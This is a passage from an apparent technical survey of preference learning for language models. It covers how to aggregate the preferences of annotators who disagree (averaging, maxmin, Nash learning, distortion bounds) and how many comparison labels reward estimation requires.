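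| The same pair twice | Persistent disagreement τ | The second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first | One extra judgment per repeated pair, after a delay |
| Choice between two with permission to abstain | Share without a strict preference, α | People don't abstain to save effort | Almost none, but fewer strict preferences |
| Favourite of three responses | Distribution of feature weights, even from one answer each | Linear reward, Luce's rule, varied responses | Reading a third response |
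| Whether each response exceeds two thresholds | Mean and spread of each response's value | Normal distribution, common rating standard | One three-level rating per response |

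## Choosing a policy for people who disagree

Even a developer who knew exactly how every type of annotator scores every response would still have to decide whose preferences the policy should serve. Take the earlier population in which 60% of annotators score A, B and C at 3, 0 and 1.5, and the other 40% score them at 0, 6 and 3. Five reasonable targets lead to five different policies:

| Target | Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average |
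|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Always B | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off type | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| No other policy beats it by majority | Always A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Match the spread of favourites | A 60%, B 40% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| One policy per type | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | 3 | 6 | 4.2 |

Average utility lets a large benefit to a few people outweigh a smaller loss to many, so calculating it requires a measure of how much each type cares. Majority comparison uses only the number of people who prefer each option, regardless of how strongly they prefer it, and is the only one of the five targets that pooled win probabilities always determine. The worst-off target doesn't depend on the sizes of the types, so a type with 1% of the population has as much influence as one with 60%. Using this target also requires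 identifying the worst-off type, and comparisons alone aren't enough to do that.

Matching gives each opinion a share of the answers proportional to its support, so people regularly get answers they dislike. It requires knowing what share of people like each response best, which pairwise labels may not determine. For example, the indifferent and divided populations differed only when annotators chose among three responses. Using a separate policy for each type of person avoids the compromise, but the system must identify each person's type. If it does so correctly for a fraction q of each group, the average utility in the example is 4.2q, which is higher than the best single policy's only when q is above 57%.

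### Why averaging has a special status

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an argument for averaging that doesn't rely on a theory of fairness. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a developer could add 10 to all of one type's rewards without contradicting any label. A rule for combining the types' rewards gives a well-defined problem only if its ranking of responses doesn't depend on those constants. The paper proves that, under weak regularity conditions, any such rule must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

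The worst-off target fails this requirement. If we add 10 to the smaller group's scores, the larger group is always worse off, so the best policy is always A. If we add 10 to the larger group's scores instead, the best policy is always B. B has the highest average utility in every case.

With two types, we can see why only weighted sums pass by plotting each response as a point whose coordinates are the two types' rewards. Changing the constants shifts all the points together. If points P and Q tie, their midpoint M must tie with them. If M ranked above P, shifting both points by half the distance from P to Q would move P to M and M to Q, so Q would rank above M and therefore above P, which contradicts the tie. The same argument shows that M can't rank below P. Repeating it for smaller and smaller segments shows that tied points lie along straight lines. Shifting those lines gives parallel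 ones, and a ranking whose ties form parallel lines is the ranking of a weighted sum.

The proof does not determine the weights. The paper weights each type by its share of the population, because any other weighting would count people unequally and would need a strong justification.

The argument's weakest assumption, already noted for pooled labels, is that a point means the same for every type. If the smaller group chooses twice as sharply, B's average falls to 1.2 and A becomes the better choice. When neither the constants nor the scales are known, averaging fails the paper's own test. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when utilities are numerical but can't be compared between people. Averaging rewards therefore requires a decision about how to compare people, and setting κ to 1 for everyone in software is one such decision.

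### Averaging with more or less information about annotators

With anonymous labels, no method can reliably rank responses by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends this result, described earlier for the Bradley-Terry model, to any continuous model of choice. It then asks whether one can at least improve on DPO. Write Δ for the average over annotators of the reward difference between two responses, and V for its variance. Expanding the logistic function around Δ gives

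pooled win probability ≈ σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)·V.

DPO uses only the first term. Adding the second requires V, and the paper proves that no M-estimator (a method that minimises an average loss over the records) can estimate V consistently from anonymous labels. The indifferent and divided populations described earlier produce the same pooled labels, although V is 0 in one and 9 in the other.

Linking each label to another by the same person removes this obstacle. One can train a model to predict the probability that a person picks both y over y′ and z over z′, then use the same pair for both comparisons. Subtracting the squared win probability from this prediction gives the variance of the win probability across people. Dividing that variance by σ′(Δ)² gives approximately V. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model has to generalise to repeated pairs, which it may never have seen.

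The correction works best when disagreements are mild. If we divide all the preferences in the opening example by ten, the true average difference between A and B is −0.060. DPO fits −0.054, and the correction moves this to −0.057, removing half the error. At the original size, even with the correct variance, the approximation puts A's win probability at 100.2%, while the actual figure is 57.3%.

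Suppose instead that someone from every type labels every pair, and that the types are equally common. Consistent learning is then possible by keeping only the unanimous records and running DPO on them with β multiplied by the number of types. This works because the logistic function σ satisfies σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, so the odds that all types pick y rather than all picking y′ are e raised to the sum of their reward differences. For example, if two equally common types prefer A by 3 and by −6, they agree on only 5% of records. Both choose A in 4.7% of those, which gives the correct total reward difference of −3 and average of −1.5.

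The other 95% of the labels are wasted, and the waste grows quickly with the number of types. Ten types that are all indifferent would agree only 0.2% of the time. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies has to discard every record on which the types disagree. Those policies encode only the average reward, while the frequency of each pattern of disagreement depends on the types' individual rewards.

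Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this conflict. The developer averages the models' scores, uses the averages to relabel the dataset, and runs DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data and converges to the right policy, but the developer must know the types and train and store several models.

The paper tested the unanimous-records method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The comparison favors the method, because the researchers drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed and left the discarded labels out of the comparison.

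### The price of anonymity

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows how much average utility a developer can lose in the worst case by using anonymous labels. In the paper's model, every annotator gives each response a utility between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which this ratio is largest. The paper assumes unlimited labels, so distortion reflects losses from information missing from the labels and from the method's failure to use the information they contain, but not from sampling error.

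The flattening of the logistic curve again causes the loss. Near zero, a small difference in utility changes the win probability at a rate of κ/4 per unit. A difference of 1 raises it by only σ(κ) − ½ in total. A unit of utility therefore has more effect on the labels when many people each have a small preference than when a few people each have a large one. The ratio of the two rates is

(κ/4) / (σ(κ) − ½) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ)/(1 − e^−κ).

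This value is about 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.53 at κ = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many responses and each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion.

The proof constructs a case where comparisons cannot identify the one good response among many mediocre ones. Let κ be 5. A minority of 19.9% values response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks a and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so overall a wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs are tied too, so every comparison is equivalent to a fair coin toss, and no method can find a except by luck. Yet a has an average utility of 0.199, which is 2.48 times the 0.080 of each other response. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks toward zero and the minority's share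 shrinks with it to preserve the tie.

If each annotator supplies several linked comparisons, a method might identify response *a* from the fact that the same people keep choosing it. Even then, the bound applies to any method that rarely selects a response that loses to every other response by majority. This includes most voting rules that people consider sensible.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a game. Two policies each respond to the same prompt, and the policy whose response a random annotator prefers wins. The method looks for an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every opponent. Such a policy always exists because the game has the same rules for both players. The method needs a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, but it doesn't assume that a single score explains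 those preferences. Without a KL penalty, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965.

If one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. The interesting case is a Condorcet cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. The winning margins are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. In equilibrium, each response must break even against the policy's own mixture, which gives these conditions:

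A breaks even: 0.10·p(B) = 0.30·p(C)

B breaks even: 0.20·p(C) = 0.10·p(A)

So B is three times as likely as C, and A is twice as likely. The policy is A 33.3%, B 50% and C 16.7%. (C then breaks even too, since 0.30 × 0.333 = 0.20 × 0.5.)

In practice, developers add the usual KL penalty for each player. The equilibrium policy then satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself. This shows the main difference from fitting a reward. A fitted reward ranks responses by how they do against whatever the developer happened to sample for annotation, while Nash learning judges them against what the trained policy would actually say. Finding such a policy is harder, because the opponent changes during training. Halpern and colleagues note that methods for open-ended text approach the equilibrium through self-play, in which the policy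 competes with responses from its own earlier versions.

### What Nash learning guarantees

Nash learning matches the lower bound on distortion. To prove this, let π\* be the policy with the highest average utility, U\*, and let U be the average utility of the Nash policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including π\*. The slopes of the logistic curve imply that its win probability against π\* exceeds one half by at most (κ/4)U − (σ(κ) − ½)U\*. This bound therefore can't be negative, so U\* is at most (κ/4)/(σ(κ) − ½) times U.

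Standard reward training without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score when annotators compare independently drawn responses. The table gives the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove, evaluated at three values of κ:

| κ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
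| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Reward training does worse because it compares two responses by how each does against a third. In the construction for κ = 5, responses c, b and a have average utilities in the ratio 1 to 2.53 to 3.48, and nearly all comparisons involve b. The curve reduces a's advantage over b to a tie and turns b's advantage over c into a narrow loss. The fitted reward therefore ranks c first, although c has the lowest average utility of the three.

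The gap can be much larger when a KL limit keeps the policy near its reference. Again let κ be 5, and suppose that responses of type c are common in the annotation data but the reference policy almost never produces them, instead answering a or b with equal probability. A minority of 2.5% values b at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Against c, b wins 3.1% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers it, and a wins 3.0%. If a and b each make up less than 0.3% of the sampled responses, their direct comparisons hardly affect the fit, so b gets the higher reward. The KL limit rules out c, so the trained policy produces b, with an average utility of 0.025. Producing a would have given 0.195, or 7.8 times as much.

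A similar population at κ = 10 gives a ratio above 600, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the gap can grow exponentially in κ. DPO has the same weakness. Nash learning avoids it because its opponents must also stay near the reference policy. It therefore compares a with b directly, and a wins 71% of the time. Its guarantee, relative to the best policy within the same KL limit, is the same for every reference policy and every limit. The guarantee holds even when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, whereas the distortion of reward training can then be unbounded.

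These worst cases were built to make the methods fail. In the opening example, dividing the scores by 6 puts them between 0 and 1 with κ = 6. Nash learning and reward training both pick A, whose average utility is 0.3, while B's is 0.4. The ratio is 1.33, well below Nash learning's upper bound of 3.01. The exponential gap also depends on annotators comparing responses that the reference policy almost never produces. When the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, as is common, nobody knows whether the gap can be exponential.

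How often each response is sampled can decide the winner in less artificial settings too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and then varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. This changed the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. However, these are opinion polls rather than chatbot answers, and the rewards rest on an assumed choice model.

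Another limitation is that a ratio of utilities requires a meaningful zero. If even the worst response leaves everyone fairly well off, all the ratios move toward 1. The guarantee also provides little information about realistic amounts of data. With a and b each at 0.3% of the sampled responses, only about one record in 56,000 compares them directly. Nash learning requires the probability that a beats b, so it must either collect far more labels or rely on its preference model to infer that probability from other pairs.

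### Objections to Nash learning

An option's share of the equilibrium can fall when the option becomes more popular. In the cycle above, suppose A beats B 65% of the time instead of 55%, with nothing else changed. The new equilibrium is A 25%, B 37.5% and C 37.5%, which gives A a smaller share than before. B, which beats C, now appears less often, so C appears more often, and C beats A. An annotator who wants to see more of A would therefore have to hide a preference for A over B.

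A more basic objection is that Nash learning follows majorities even when the minority has much more at stake. In the opening example, it always answers A, which gives nothing to the 40% who strongly prefer B. Liu and colleagues describe the method as able to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, when no pair is tied, it mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority. Any such mixture contains at least three responses. So the method preserves minority views when majorities form a cycle, whatever the size of the minority, but if one response beats all the others, it ignores even a minority of 49%.

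Liu and colleagues also prove that a response that beats all others becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. With three annotators who rank by the Luce model with bounded strengths, the probability that such a response exists falls roughly as 1/√n, and with an even number of annotators it falls roughly as 1/n. This is an advance, because social choice theorists had solved the problem only for uniformly random rankings. But the result has the same weakness as support for diversity as their result on cycles, because the mixing comes from small panels that misrepresent the population.

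Near-copies can also cause problems. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery but approximate ones can, however close they are. Suppose A beats every other response, and someone adds a paraphrase that beats A 50.1% of the time and does as well as A against the rest. A's probability then drops from 100% to zero. Users would barely notice, since the two texts are nearly the same, but a training process that responds to such small differences may be unstable.

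*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the game's payoff can't, in general, guarantee the matching policy. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from the pairwise win probabilities guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to that policy. Standard training can reach the matching policy when the Bradley-Terry model is true. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, people choose A, B and C 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time under Luce's rule, and the KL-penalised policy gives the same probabilities when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Nash learning without a penalty would always answer A.

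When the Bradley-Terry model fails, another way to achieve matching is to train an ensemble of reward models that together reproduce the observed win rates. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, about 60% of the models should score A higher. Halpern and colleagues describe this approach, which doesn't require sorting annotators into groups first. Sampling one model for each answer then keeps the variety of opinion in the output. But an ensemble that splits evenly between A and B fits an indifferent population as well as a divided one, so its members needn't correspond to real groups of people.

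### Protecting the worst-off type

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) estimates several reward functions by expectation-maximisation, the method EM-DPO uses, and trains one policy to maximise the smallest of the types' average rewards. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives sample bounds for this kind of objective and others, including Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, favours equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

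If every type's estimated average reward is within ε of the truth for every policy, then choosing the policy with the highest minimum estimate guarantees the worst-off type a true average reward at most 2ε below the highest minimum any policy can achieve. This requires accurate estimates for small types too, which can take many labels. If a type makes up 5% of randomly recruited annotators, estimating its reward takes 20 times as many labels in total as it would take to reach the same accuracy if everyone belonged to it. Developers can avoid this by recruiting more people from small groups, if they know who belongs to them. If an algorithm has to infer the types, it may assign a small group's labels to a larger one, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

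Later work has shown that the constants in people's utilities are a problem. The theorem on affine rules excludes both the worst-off target and Nash welfare. In the example of Halpern and colleagues, adding 10 to the utilities of the half who got 1 changes the products of utilities to 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, which reverses the choice. One can fix the constants by setting the utility of each type's worst response to zero, but this assumes that all types are equally badly off with their worst response, a value judgment that no comparison can confirm.

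Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, where a type's regret is how many points it loses compared with its own best policy. Adding a constant to all of a type's scores doesn't change its regret, because both policies' scores shift equally. In the opening example, the solution is to answer A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, which leaves each group 2 points below its best. The theorem on affine rules doesn't rule this out, because regret depends on all the available responses, not only the one being judged. The drawback is that adding a response one group loves can change how the policy divides its answers between A and B. Comparing regrets also still requires points to be comparable across types.

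If rewards are weighted sums of features, two linked answers per annotator identify the distribution of types. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer could then optimise any welfare function. The linear form also fixes the additive constant in each person's reward, but only by assuming that a response whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone.

### Learning a reward for each person

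Fitting a separate reward for each person takes too much data if the people have nothing in common. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, every annotator would need thousands of comparisons. Zhong and colleagues reduce that number by assuming that everyone's reward weights are combinations of a few shared patterns, as do Park and colleagues (2024) in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

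Suppose there are ten patterns and 1,000 annotators. The patterns contain 40,960 unknown numbers and the annotators' own combinations add 10,000, which makes about 51 per person instead of 4,096. As more annotators join, each one needs to supply less of the data for learning the patterns, and the error for each person comes to depend mainly on their own ten numbers. This is the main reason the sample bounds are encouraging. The bounds hold only if the shared patterns cover people's tastes. If someone cares about something that none of the patterns contains, their learned reward will be wrong however many questions they answer.

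Park and colleagues also consider grouping similar annotators and fitting one reward to each group. Larger groups reduce sampling error but combine people whose preferences differ more, and the best size depends on how many labels each person provides. Park and colleagues also design a way to collect opinions in which annotators gain nothing by misreporting, but it requires them to state probabilities instead of simply choosing between two responses.

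Personal policies avoid trading one group's utility against another's, which makes them attractive for matters such as tone and length. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy may still be preferable where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues add that adapting to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A developer who personalises only some answers therefore still needs a rule for combining preferences for the rest.

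## How many comparisons a reward estimate needs

To compare policies by average utility, the utility of the worst-off type or majority support, a developer has to estimate rewards or win probabilities from a limited number of labels. Estimation is easiest when all annotators share one reward and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Even then, the number of labels needed depends heavily on whether the developer wants to know only which response is better or also by how much.

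### One pair of responses

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of wins in n independent labels differs from the true probability by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For t = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at n = 738, so about 740 labels are enough for a majority to favour A with probability at least 95%. The normal approximation gave 385 for the same accuracy. Hoeffding's figure is larger because it holds for every sample size and every win probability. Deciding whether the true rate is 55% or exactly 50% is harder, because a cutoff halfway between them allows an error of only 2.5 percentage points. The same guarantee then requires about 2,950 labels.

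If a label is coded as 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to the score gap is the label minus p, where p is the probability that A wins. The variance of this derivative, p(1 − p), is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one label provides about the gap. With n labels, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

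| True gap | Win probability | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

In terms of the gap t, the information per label is 1/(2 + e^t + e^−t), so when the gap is large, each further point multiplies the required number of labels by about e. Large gaps need more labels because the estimate depends on the rare labels that favour the worse response. At a gap of 5, only one label in 149 does. Among 15,000 labels there are about 100 of these, give or take 10, and a 10% error in their number changes the estimated gap by about 0.1.

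The order of the two responses is easy to learn in this case, since a single label gets it right 99.3% of the time. Measuring such a large reward gap still takes many comparisons, as does learning the order of two responses whose rewards are close.

### When the best-fitting scores are infinite

If A's true reward exceeds B's by 5, there is a 51% chance that B never wins in 100 comparisons. In that case, the likelihood keeps rising as A's estimated reward rises, so no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. It takes about 450 comparisons to have a 95% chance that B wins at least once.

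In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the condition for finite scores with any number of responses. However we divide the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten a member of the other. If one group has won every comparison with the other, raising all its scores together makes those wins more likely and leaves the likelihood of the other results unchanged, so no finite scores fit best. If each group has beaten the other, moving their scores far apart makes at least one recorded result almost impossible, so the best-fitting scores are finite.

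This condition is stronger than requiring the compared pairs to connect the responses, because it also depends on which response won each comparison. The scores can be finite even if some pairs always have the same winner. If A always beats B and B always beats C, one win by C over A is enough to make all three scores finite.

Most language-model datasets fail Ford's condition completely if each response has its own free score, because each response appears in only one comparison. Shared features help only when there are enough comparisons. If some set of feature weights reproduces every label, doubling the weights lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that if the labels are coin tosses and the d features are in general position, such weights exist half the time with 2d comparisons, or 8,192 comparisons for 4,096 features. Labels that follow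 a real preference are easier to fit, so a finite estimate may require even more comparisons.

Azar and colleagues made a related criticism of DPO in 2023. When every recorded label favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the other response's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. This is less of a problem in practice with a separate reward model, because regularisation or early stopping usually keeps its scores finite, and the penalty can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

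Their alternative, IPO, uses a squared loss that pulls the winner's lead in log(π/π_ref) toward 1/(2β). With unlimited labels and one pair, a win rate of 100% gives a lead of 1/(2β), and 75% gives half that. Because the lead is proportional to the win probability's distance from 50%, the number of comparisons needed also no longer grows exponentially with the size of the gap. But IPO achieves this by estimating a different quantity, so it doesn't recover the annotators' reward even if they follow the Bradley-Terry model.

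### Chains, hubs and complete graphs

When annotators compare many responses, the accuracy of the estimated reward gap between any two depends on all the chains of comparisons that connect them. If we treat each compared pair as a wire whose conductance is the total information in its labels, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately the electrical resistance between the two responses.

Suppose ten responses have nearly equal scores. If annotators compare only neighbours in a chain, the estimated difference between the two ends accumulates the errors of nine steps, and each step gets only a ninth of the labels. If annotators compare every pair, any two responses are linked directly and also through each of the other eight. Each indirect route is half as informative as the direct one, so using all nine routes gives the estimate a fifth of the variance it would have from the direct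 comparisons alone.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Total labels for a standard error of 0.1, worst pair | Total labels for an average squared error of 0.01 | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 9 | 32,400 | 13,200 | 0.011 |
| One baseline against each other response | 9 | 7,200 | 6,480 | 0.111 |
| All pairs | 45 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0.222 |

A single baseline uses as few pairs as the chain but needs only twice as many labels as the complete graph for its worst pair.

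Shah and colleagues established the general theory in 2016. Their bounds use the Laplacian, a matrix that records how often annotators compare each pair, and its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, which is positive exactly when the graph is connected. For m responses with bounded scores, the total squared error of the scores is at most proportional to m/(λ₂n). λ₂ alone implies that the chain needs 20 times as many labels as the complete graph, but the actual ratio is 9 for the worst pair and 3.7 on average. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every direction of error as if it were measured as poorly as the worst one.

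Fang and colleagues note that much recent theory assumes the compared pairs form a random graph. A random graph on m responses typically becomes connected only after about (m log m)/2 pairs. For 1,000 responses that is about 3,450 pairs, whereas 999 well-chosen pairs would be enough to connect them.

Direct comparisons lose their advantage when scores are far apart. Measuring a gap of 5 directly to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 15,000 labels. If another response lies exactly halfway, comparing it with both takes 5,700 labels in total. For a gap of 10, three evenly spaced intermediate responses reduce the number of labels from 2.2 million to 23,000. The exponential factor is therefore unavoidable only when no responses of intermediate quality are available.

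### Rewards that are linear in features

If each response has its own unconstrained score, every new response adds another unknown to estimate. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, there are only d unknowns, however many responses there are. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the estimation error in this second case.

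Write r(x, y) = θ\*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of features, with length at most L, and θ\* is the vector of true weights, with length at most B. Let z_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of z_i z_iᵀ over the n comparisons. The estimate θ̂ maximises the likelihood among weight vectors of length at most B. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

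√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(w²n) + λB²),

where I is the identity matrix, C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves unspecified, and w = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). This w is the information in one label at the largest possible gap, 2LB. (The printed theorem has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof uses 2LB, because two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L.) When the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, λ can be zero. The left-hand side is then the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the compared pairs.

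The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its slope. In any direction, the average loss curves upward at least w times as fast as the squared score gaps grow. With infinite data, the slope at the true weights θ\* would be zero. With n labels, it is an average of n independent errors, and its size across d directions is about √(d/n). Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ\*, the slope at θ\* must be steep enough to offset the curvature between them, which limits the error to about √(d/n)/w.

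The factor 1/w² in the bound on the squared error is larger than necessary because the proof doesn't use the fact that lopsided pairs, where the loss curves least, also have the least noisy labels. As n grows, the mean squared error on the compared pairs approaches a value between 4d/n, when all pairs are near-ties, and d/(wn), when all have the largest possible gap. With 4,096 features, a largest gap of 5 and a target root-mean-square error of 0.1, these formulas give 1.6 million and 62 million labels. The theorem's formula gives 9 billion even with C = 1, so it is useful for seeing how the error scales but not for deciding how many labels to collect.

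Even the lowest figure far exceeds the number of comparisons in most studies. The 25,000 comparisons that Whitfill and Slocum collected would leave a typical error of at least 0.8 points if all 4,096 weights were free. In practice the weights are less free. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie near a low-dimensional surface. If 100 directions contain nearly all the variation, 40,000 comparisons could bring the error down to 0.1 in the near-tie case. The term λB² accounts for the error in the remaining directions, which only the assumed bound B limits.

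The guarantee also depends on the pair. For a new pair whose features differ by z, the error can be as large as √(zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z) times the right-hand side of the bound. This multiplier is large when z points in a direction that few comparisons covered. Small errors on the training pairs therefore don't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may produce responses unlike those that annotators compared.

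### Ranking several responses at once

Annotators can also rank K responses to the same prompt. A developer can fit the reward to the whole ranking, or split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the reward to those as if they were separate comparisons, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights if the rankings follow the Luce model.

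The pairs from a ranking contain less information than separate labels, because the order of some pairs determines the order of others. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. When all K responses have equal scores, a ranking provides as much information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K) labels on randomly chosen pairs. Splitting the ranking into pairs reduces this number to 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)).

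| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent separate labels, whole ranking | Equivalent separate labels, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting rankings therefore loses 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings also gave smaller errors than splitting them, and the difference was larger for nine responses than for four. Their upper bounds favor splitting, because the bound on the squared error for whole rankings has an extra factor of K⁴, but they attribute that factor to a loose proof.

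Treating the split pairs as independent when calculating confidence intervals would be a more serious mistake. For nine responses, the true variance is 3.3 times the variance calculated that way.

Ranking can still save annotators time. Ranking four responses is as informative as 3.8 labels, but collecting 3.8 separate comparisons would require reading nearly eight responses. The saving depends on people ranking the fourth response as carefully as the first. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask about no more than seven options.

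### Neural reward models

The linear theorem doesn't cover a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, but the extension contains a term proportional to the reward's curvature with respect to those parameters. That term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the bound doesn't show that the estimate converges, a problem they leave open.

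Sun and colleagues, who compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers, prove a convergence rate for neural reward models under smoothness assumptions. Rates of this type come from nonparametric statistics, where in the standard case the squared error of estimating a function with s derivatives in d dimensions falls as n^(−2s/(2s + d)). For s = 2 and d = 10, halving the typical error takes 128 times as many labels, compared with four times as many in the linear model. For d = 4,096, no feasible dataset would noticeably reduce the error. A rate like this can explain the success of real reward models only if their rewards depend on far fewer dimensions.

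Pukdee and colleagues instead relate the error to two properties, connectivity and margin. Take two reward functions f and g that the model could represent. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value, over all such f and g, of

The ratio is the average squared difference between the score gaps of f and g on compared pairs, divided by the average variance of f − g over test responses to a prompt.

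If the connectivity degree is close to zero, two rewards can agree on almost everything annotators compared and still differ on the test responses. The connectivity degree is equivalent to λ₂ of the Laplacian when scores are free, and to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ when rewards are linear.

When the model can represent the true reward, their theorem bounds the mean squared error in test score gaps by a constant times

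(1/connectivity) × (1/w) × (R + M·√(log(2/δ)/n)).

w is the information in one label at the largest gap the model can produce, so the exponential factor appears again. M depends on the bound on the scores. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the model's score gaps can match random signs on the n training pairs. For a suitably restricted network, R falls as 1/√n, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many labels. For a network that can memorise random labels, R may not fall at all, and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

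The model orders a pair correctly if its error in the score gap is smaller than the margin, which is the size of the true gap. Suppose the root-mean-square error in the gaps is 0.5 points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error is 1 point or more on at most 25% of test pairs. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 point, the model therefore orders at least 65% of all test pairs correctly.

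Pukdee and colleagues tested both properties with the 16 synthetic items they used to study misspecification. Spacing the true scores evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible, raised accuracy substantially when there were few labels. To vary connectivity, they drew the rejected responses mostly from the worst items, evenly from all of them, or mostly from the best. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

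They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Margin of the learned reward | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
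| PKU-SafeRLHF, mainly about safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both margin and connectivity. Their results are consistent with this, but four datasets are too few to test a two-variable explanation well. HH-RLHF has higher margin and connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though the difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because the test pairs come from it.

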